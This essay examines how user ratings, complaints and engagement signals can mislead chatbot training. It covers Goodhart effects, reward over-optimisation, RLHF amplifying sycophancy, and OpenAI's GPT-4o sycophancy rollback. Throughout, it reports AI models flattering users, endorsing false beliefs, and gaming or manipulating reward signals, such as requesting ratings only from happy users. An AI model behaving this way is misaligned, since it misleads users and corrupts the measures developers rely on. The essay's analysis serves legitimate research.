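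Nam and colleagues looked only for emotion, using a language model to classify the sentiment of each follow-up message to Google's coding assistant. The model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all messages, over 13 times as many as had a rating. Around 7% were negative and 1% positive. The model's labels matched those of human readers three times out of four. An early version classified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that separated the error log from what the developer had written.

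This method misses users who don't send another message. About a third of conversations with Google's assistant consisted of a single message. Some of those developers presumably got what they needed while others gave up, but the record is the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues found that the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they found people congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused. On Chatbot Arena, some users praised a model to encourage it to go further. A developer who counted all praise as success would count these cases as successes too.

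Even a sincere complaint may apply only to the person making it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe might then say it should have been vegan, but most people who ask for pasta would not want that change. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to decide which complaints in real conversations should affect the answer given to everyone. The model kept 47.9% of them, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

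The same researchers tested whether complaints contain information that a model could not work out without them. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve the answers with or without a simulated user complaint. In one example, they removed the condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. A large model fixed 86% of the errors without the complaint and 96% with it, while a small model fixed 43% and 78%. Complaints from real conversations produced similar gains, but those results are less certain because human readers and the AI judge agreed only weakly about whether a real complaint had been resolved.

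Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had an AI judge choose between the two revisions without showing it the complaint. For planted errors that the large model had fixed only when given the complaint, the judge chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues, who called complaints a noisy signal, had also relied on automatic scoring. On Chatbot Arena conversations, they compared new answers written using the complaint with answers written from scratch. The answers that used the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19% when it was not. Part of the noise may therefore come from the scoring. Complaints are the richest signal users give for finding faults, though whether developers should train on them is a separate question.

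### Kept edits and long sessions

Some signals come from what people do with a reply. For example, Cursor records which edits stay in a user's code. This has an advantage over a rating because the programmer needs the code to work and will probably remove an edit that fails. But the record doesn't distinguish edits the programmer tested from edits they never read, and a security hole may stay for years because nothing visibly breaks. Nam and colleagues add that acceptance rates suit autocomplete, where people take or reject each suggestion, better than chat, where they may learn something from a reply without copying any of it.

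Session length is easy to record for every user but hard to interpret. Negative conversations with Google's coding assistant lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Developers stayed in the negative conversations because the assistant had not yet solved their problem.

Search engine developers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's managers had been hoping to increase both numbers, so the bug counted as a success by their measures. But the numbers rose because people who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements.

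The team dealt with the puzzle by breaking the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users.

A session here is a run of searches that ends after half an hour without activity. The experiment fixes the number of users in each group. When a search engine improves, queries per session should usually fall because people finish sooner, provided they are not giving up. Sessions per user should rise, because people bring more of their questions to a search engine that answers them. Bing therefore made sessions per user its main measure.

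The total number of queries can be misleading for some time. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 in total. Worse results then raise this to 2.3 queries a session, and the person starts to use the service less, with only nine sessions a month. The total is now 20.7, still higher than before.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Bing's frustrated users knew they were frustrated, but people can also spend a long time on something willingly and regret it afterwards. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach.

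Their model treats a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective one. The user sees a series of posts or videos. After each one, the impulsive self takes over with probability p and moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it still wants more, and after each item it goes on wanting more with probability q. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever they could have been doing elsewhere. The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, knowing how the impulsive self behaves.

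If the two selves act independently, the user consumes on average 1 / (1 − q) items that the reflective self wanted. Then the impulsive self adds p / (1 − p) items that it did not want. The average session length L and the user's net benefit U are therefore

L = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

U = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p).

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants ten items. With p at 0.5, the session lasts 11 items on average and the benefit is 9. If the platform then makes its content harder to put down and p rises to 0.9, sessions grow to 19 items while the benefit falls to 1. In an A/B test on session length, this would look like a great improvement. If p goes above about 0.91, the expected benefit of a visit turns negative and the reflective self stops coming. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain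 heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

The platform could also have reached 19 items by making its content better. If p had stayed at 0.5 and the reflective self had come to want 18 items instead of ten, the session would have been just as long but the benefit would have been 17, so session length doesn't distinguish the two changes.

The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that engagement is always a bad measure, because people who consume more of some kinds of content are better off. They suggest that platforms identify this content by combining data on behaviour with even a small amount of other data.

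*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, reports an audit of Twitter conducted in February 2023. The researchers surveyed about 800 users on the tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking chose for them and on the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Among the political tweets, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones.

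Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but people saw fewer tweets from their political opponents, so stated preferences are not a complete specification either. They do show, however, that a ranking can be popular on average and still make one kind of content worse, according to its readers.

### Coming back

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits are a better guide to the user's considered judgement than time spent. Bing's choice of measure fits this. The argument depends on users accurately predicting how a visit will go, because someone who always expects to stay for five minutes but stays for an hour will keep coming back.

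Return visits are also slow to measure and have many causes. Nam and colleagues compared developers' sentiment over four weeks with whether they used Google's assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment explained about 2% of the variation in use. When a user leaves, the AI company does not learn which reply caused it.

Some people return because they find it hard to manage without the assistant, and they would score well on any measure of loyalty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a small group of people who consulted Anthropic's assistant Claude compulsively, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first.

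### When people approve of what harms them

Researchers have to measure both approval and benefit to find out whether they differ. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did so for personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up either to side with them or to challenge them.

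After one conversation, people whose chatbot took their side were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer comparing the two chatbots on either ratings or intention to return would have chosen the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment measured what people said they would do about the conflict but did not check whether they did it.

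Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users had detected sycophancy by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, or by putting the same question to another model. Many were annoyed. Others, often people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation and said it helped them. People who discuss chatbots on Reddit are not typical users, but their accounts suggest that approving ratings of warm replies are not always mistakes, because a lonely person may know that a reply is meant to be kind and value it for that.

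In the tutoring trial by Bastani and colleagues, students did not notice that the ordinary chat tutor had left them worse off. Students who used the safer tutor thought they had done better in the exam than classmates who had worked without AI, but they had done about the same. A survey would have correctly ranked the safer tutor above the ordinary one, but it would also have suggested that the safer tutor improved students' performance, and the exam results showed no such benefit.

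In the largest study of this kind, Sharma and colleagues looked through real conversations for exchanges that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the person values or does next. In one severe example, a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot. In another, a user has the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner and sends them unchanged.

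The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). When beliefs were distorted, the chatbot seldom invented anything and more often agreed with what the user already thought, and the user built on that.

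Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. This shows that users were not, on the whole, marking these conversations down. But the ratings came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

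Some transcripts showed that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them, or accepted its moral verdict, and it had gone wrong. Many of these users expressed regret, and some said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it, and most of these users still believed it.

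## Why does optimising an incomplete measure harm what it leaves out?

Training an AI tutor on thumbs-ups that record only whether students liked a reply can reduce how much they learn, rather than leaving learning roughly as it was. A reply has limited room and a student has limited attention, so a tutor that uses more of both to please the student has less of them for teaching.

### Effort goes where the reward is

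In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem for an employee with several tasks. The employer cannot watch the work, so it pays according to noisy measures of the results. The employee dislikes risk, and the burden of effort depends on the total across all tasks, so working harder at one makes extra effort on the others more burdensome. Under these assumptions, a bigger bonus for one task pulls effort away from the rest. If an important task has no usable measure, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. One of their examples was paying teachers by test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

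*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that designing a reward for an AI system is a closely related problem. Parts of the 1991 model do not apply, since an AI does not get tired or worry about an uncertain wage, but the competition between tasks does, and so does something like unpaid work. An AI tutor trained to imitate good teachers already gives hints before anyone rewards it for them, and a reward for thumbs-ups can train that habit away.

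Suppose the tutor divides its effort in each reply between visible ease, v, and lasting learning, h, with v + h = 1. The true value of the reply is

√v + √h.

Because of the square roots, the first bit of effort on either quality adds more value than the last. An even split gives the highest true value, 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. If the company rewards only √v, training pushes v to 1 and h to 0, and the true value falls to 1.00. If the reward also counts learning, but at a quarter of its proper weight, training settles where h is a sixteenth of v. The tutor then puts only about 6% of its effort into learning, but the true value rises to about 1.21, which recovers about half of the loss.

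The result also depends on where training starts and how long it continues. Suppose the company's first tutor is stern, with v = 0.2 and a true value of 1.34. Rewarding ease alone raises the true value to 1.41 at v = 0.5, but it is back to 1.34 by v = 0.8 and then falls to 1.00. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who checked the tutor properly after a short run would find that both the reward and the true value had risen, and might reasonably decide to keep training.

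*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximises a reward that depends on only some of these features. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature, and score higher.

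This may be tolerable if the omitted features cannot fall very low. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when each feature brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The machine then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whichever features the reward includes and however the machine optimises it. In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls below where it started. The same happens when they reward any other pair of features.

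In the tutoring example the loss stops at 0.41, because effort on learning cannot go below zero. Bastani and colleagues found that real students can end up worse off than with no tutor.

The company might try to fix the reward by adding things that lead to learning, such as attempting practice problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how this can backfire even when the extra reward is small. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The faulty reward also gives M/20 for every step the system spends at a stage on the way to the goal. Suppose each round trip to the goal takes 100 steps. A system that repeats the trip averages little more than M/100 a step, while one that stays at that stage averages M/20, nearly five times as much. A tutor with a reward like this could keep a student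 practising for ever.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Competition for effort is only one reason a measure can stop tracking its goal. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain them in *Embedded Agency* and suggest that, as optimisation gets stronger, they tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

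*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the company tries 50 versions of the tutor's instructions and keeps the one with the most thumbs-ups. The winner is probably both good and lucky. If luck and real quality vary equally between versions, a winner that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points better. The company still gains, but less than it expected. It can correct its expectations by shrinking extreme scores towards the average. If the noise is the same for every version, this doesn't change which version ranks first.

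In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated in the data, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Students may often thank the tutor after they have understood something. If the company rewards thanks, the tutor can get more of them by ending each reply with a cheerful goodbye, without improving students' understanding of algebra.

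*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. Suppose students have rated explanations of between 50 and 200 words, and the longer ones were better because they left less out. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn that longer is better. Training then pushes the tutor towards explanations of 1,000 words, a length no student has rated, and the reward model keeps giving them higher scores. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised models produce very long answers when a short one would have been better. They also suggest that this kind of failure resembles the omitted features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied.

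*Adversarial* Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation of the measure. People outside the system can do this, for example by organising a campaign of false ratings. The system itself might also learn to do it, perhaps by asking for a rating only when the student sounds happy. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough range of strategies is bound to include some that manipulate the measure, even if nobody intended it. Weak optimisation gives little warning, because these strategies may not appear until the search is powerful enough to find them.

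A fix for one kind of problem may not help with another. More ratings would reduce the role of luck in choosing among 50 sets of instructions, but a million more thank-you messages would not show whether prompting people to say thanks helps them learn.

### When errors are occasionally huge

Regressional Goodhart seems mild because the example assumed that errors are of ordinary size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked what happens when they are not. They write the measure as

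M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and then look at how G behaves among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, they quickly become so rare that they hardly matter. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, they stay common enough for a determined search to find them.

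Suppose the quality of the tutor's possible replies is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores it exactly except for one reply in 1,000, which contains something that wrongly adds hundreds of points. These errors vary so much in size that quality has almost no effect on which faulty score is highest. The company generates several replies to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The average score of the reply it keeps rises as it generates more candidates. The average quality of that reply rises from about 9.1 with 10 candidates to 9.4 with 100, but drops to 6.8 with 1,000 because the set usually contains a faulty score. With 10,000 it is about 5, the same as picking a reply at random.

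El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a result of this kind for a goal spread evenly over a limited range and an independent error that follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the quality of the chosen candidates first improves, then falls back to what it would be with no selection. Past a certain point, higher-scoring candidates within the top group tend to be worse.

In that case the optimisation is wasted, but the company ends up no worse off than if it had chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang got an outcome worse than random by letting the error depend on the goal, so that very large errors were most likely among the worst candidates. The average quality of the top scorers then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. For the tutor, this would mean that the worst replies, such as a confident, flattering and completely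 wrong solution, were the most likely to get absurdly high scores.

Even when a measure correlates highly with the goal, selecting strictly on it can do harm. If the correlation is 0.99 and the errors are normal, the measure remains useful until the company is choosing roughly the best one in 50 billion. If the errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that choosing more strictly than the top 14% may do harm at the same correlation. To choose the top 1% safely, the company would need a correlation of about 0.99995. Testing a reward model on typical replies cannot show that such strict selection is safe, because the test will include very few of the high-scoring replies that optimisation selects.

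They also simulated a system that learns what to recommend by asking users whether they want more or less of something. Users' stated preferences drift towards what they have already been shown, and the designers choose among 100,000 versions using a test that underestimates this drift. The test results correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the version that did best in the test gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available version gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it illustrates why a test on past data can fail after release, when the system starts to change the people whose reactions it depends on.

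Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which they think is probably untrue of deployed systems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalisation without this assumption.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's replies.

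They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n replies the proxy scores highest. To describe how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*. This looks at the replies the new model gives and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. If every reply the model now gives is 20 times as probable as before, the KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3. Gao and colleagues took its square root as the distance, d, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R well:

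Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original model. For each method, the coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best choice would be about 150 candidates per prompt, and with 24 million the company would do no better than if it took the first reply. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same distance represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for a given improvement.

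Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up better as optimisation continued. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Adding a penalty for KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

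These curves are limited as evidence about users because the "true" reward was itself a model. The experiment measures how a proxy departs from this gold model's judgements, but it doesn't measure how those judgements differ from what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In the tutoring case, the gold model would correspond to a perfect predictor of thumbs-ups, so the curves would show when training stops making students happier with the replies. Training could start to harm learning well before that.

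Developers can reduce the first problem by collecting fresh ratings as the model changes. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the gold score. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Fresh ratings don't help with the second problem. If students prefer full solutions to hints, each new round of ratings will record the same preference.

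Over-optimisation also occurs where researchers can calculate the true reward exactly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. They paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees, and optimised the proxies with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This suggests that harm is common but not inevitable, though the figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often chat models will have this problem.

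### How a 60% preference becomes 98% agreement

Even if a reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, training can turn their slight preference into a strong habit in the AI. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens when a user states a false belief and the AI can agree with it or correct it.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, and 60% of the time raters prefer the one that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing reply's score is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

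Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The number λ is the KL penalty, which sets how much reward the model has to gain to justify each unit of change. Let p₀ be the probability that the starting model agrees, p the probability after training, and g the gap in reward. Training chooses p to maximise

p × g − λ × [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))].

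At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, which gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + g / λ.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(g/λ). With g = ln 1.5 and λ = 0.1, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that agreed 50% of the time before training agrees about 98% of the time afterwards.

The penalty makes a large difference. With λ = 1, the same model would agree 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With λ = 0.5 it would agree 69% of the time, and with λ = 0.2, 88%. The starting point also matters. At λ = 0.1, a model that initially agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time would reach about 37%, and one that never agreed would still never agree. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is already confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from this effect.

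Real models choose among a huge number of replies, but the argument is similar. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, let r be its reward, and let w = e^(r/λ). The best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by w, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If E stands for an average over the original model's replies, the new rate of agreement is E[Aw] / E[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], gives

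change in agreement = (E[Aw] − E[A] × E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / E[w].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since w is always positive, agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have higher values of w. With weak training (a large λ), this depends on whether agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. The same formula applies to any other trait a developer can label, such as flattery or length.

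Strong training can have the opposite effect to weak training, because w gives so much weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, have a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak training (λ = 2) raises the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 55%. Strong training (λ = 0.5) lowers it from 50% to 15%, because the unusually good corrections get most of the weight. More optimisation is therefore not always worse, even when the average reward favours the wrong kind of reply.

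The kind of reply that wins most comparisons can still have the lower average reward, because the gap in average reward depends on the average log-odds, which gives extra weight to lopsided choices. Suppose raters prefer the reply that agrees 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be outrageous. Replies that agree win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the alternatives.

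The derivation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that finds the exact optimum. The log-odds result also requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry form, at least approximately. Shapira and colleagues note that real reward models and training are only approximate, and that over-optimisation could change the outcome. The 98% figure shows how strong the effect could be, but it isn't a forecast for any particular product.

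To test whether real reward models score agreement more highly, they used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The instructions used to produce the two sets of replies may also have given them different styles, so some of the gap could come from higher scores for an encouraging tone.

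Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. If they are right, the bias is a particular problem for deployment feedback. Paid annotators may not share the user's mistake, but in deployment the rater is nearly always the user who wrote the prompt.

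### When optimisation does no harm

Optimising an incomplete measure is safe while the quality it omits rises with it. If the tutor gives a hint with a wrong sign, correcting the hint will please students and help them learn. A new product may have many faults like this, and ratings will help to remove them. The conflict begins when the tutor runs out of changes that both please students and help them learn, and can only raise its ratings by giving up some teaching.

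Stopping training early can also prevent harm. The stern tutor that starts at v = 0.2 improves until v = 0.5, and at v = 0.7 it is still better than when it started. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the company keeps the bonus small so that the unpaid work still gets done.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way to continue by changing the reward as the situation changes. At each point, the person rewards the features on which extra resources would currently do the most good. At v = 0.2, a little more effort on ease is worth twice as much as the same effort on learning, so the company should reward ease. At v = 0.5 the two are worth the same, and beyond that the company should reward learning instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step is an improvement if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often the person checks on it.

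Their proof also assumes that the person can observe every feature, including those the reward leaves out. A company that has only thumbs-ups cannot do this, because its ratings rise in the same way on both sides of v = 0.5. It would need an occasional exam to find out whether more ease is still helping. Exams are much too slow to use as a reward for every reply, but the company can still use them to decide when to stop increasing ease.

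## What happened when companies trained on live user feedback?

To find out what user ratings leave out, a company has to measure it another way. OpenAI wasn't separately measuring sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and that update is the best-documented case of user feedback making a chatbot worse. Chai, Meta and Cursor have also published results from optimising their systems on live feedback. These accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and publish, though OpenAI, Meta and Cursor report faults as well as gains.

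### How OpenAI made GPT-4o too eager to please

OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations), fresher data, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, among other things.

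Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. As an invented example, suppose that when a user is wrong, the old mix of rewards scores a polite correction 1 point above agreement, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.4. After any one change, the correction still leads by 0.6. After all three, agreement leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger.

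OpenAI called part of this explanation an early assessment. It knows that it added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the finished model was more sycophantic. Training the same update without that reward and comparing the two models could have shown how much the reward contributed, but neither of OpenAI's posts on the incident reports such a comparison. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

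The problem may also predate this update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models also often score agreement above correction, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users cannot be the only source of sycophancy.

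### Why the launch tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs the model on stored test sets, checks its safety, asks experienced staff to talk to it and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. For this launch, results on the stored tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experienced staff said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. No launch test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

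OpenAI had good metrics, but a few testers were uneasy. It went with the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used the same kind of signal as a reward. If training earns a model more thumbs-ups by making it more agreeable, the model will also do better on a test that counts thumbs-ups. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but people who enjoy agreement are likely to prefer a more agreeable model and use it more.

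The New York Times gave a more specific account, which The Decoder summarises. A version known inside OpenAI as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's posts do not mention return visits. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the newspaper is right, its account casts doubt on that remedy, because return visits are a longer-term signal than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and they also favoured the sycophantic version.

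Feedback was much more useful once OpenAI used it to diagnose problems. By the weekend, people were complaining publicly that the model gave misplaced praise. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

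Users' complaints exposed a fault that their ratings had hidden. A developer who reads complaints needs only a few clear examples, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. People reading someone else's conversation can probably also recognise flattery more easily because it isn't directed at them. OpenAI could judge the examples against its Model Spec, which already had the right rule, that models should not be sycophantic, even though the company's rewards and tests had not enforced it.

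OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try new models early. These volunteers may not help much if they enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. A more important promise was to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. Before the April launch, OpenAI had heard its testers' doubts but had no rule for giving them more weight than the A/B results.

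### When users ask for the behaviour back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Altman invited questions on Reddit, and the thread quickly filled with complaints, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways.

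These users were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. But GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people even without that update, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some users had become attached to it.

Subscribers told OpenAI that they wanted time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

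The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. People had to pay for access to GPT-4o and then select it, so the figure doesn't show how many would have liked to use it. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. But a Reddit thread full of complaints doesn't show what most users want either.

A developer facing such complaints should first find out which part of the behaviour people miss. GPT-4o's users said they missed its warmth and its help with creative work, and that they needed time to adjust. OpenAI could provide all three without giving up its rule against sycophancy, because none of them requires a model to endorse false beliefs. The complaints showed that OpenAI's idea of a good assistant had left something out. A developer could test whether users' wishes conflict with its specification by offering the same users a model that is equally warm but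 disagrees when they are wrong, and seeing whether that satisfies them.

If users still want the agreement, the conflict is real, and counting how many want it will not settle it. Some people knowingly want flattery, for example from a character in a game, and a developer has little reason to refuse them. But a person whose false belief the chatbot confirms doesn't know what they are choosing. A setting that stopped a model from disagreeing would probably appeal most to the people it could harm most, so the developer can reasonably refuse to offer it, explain why, and give people time to adjust.

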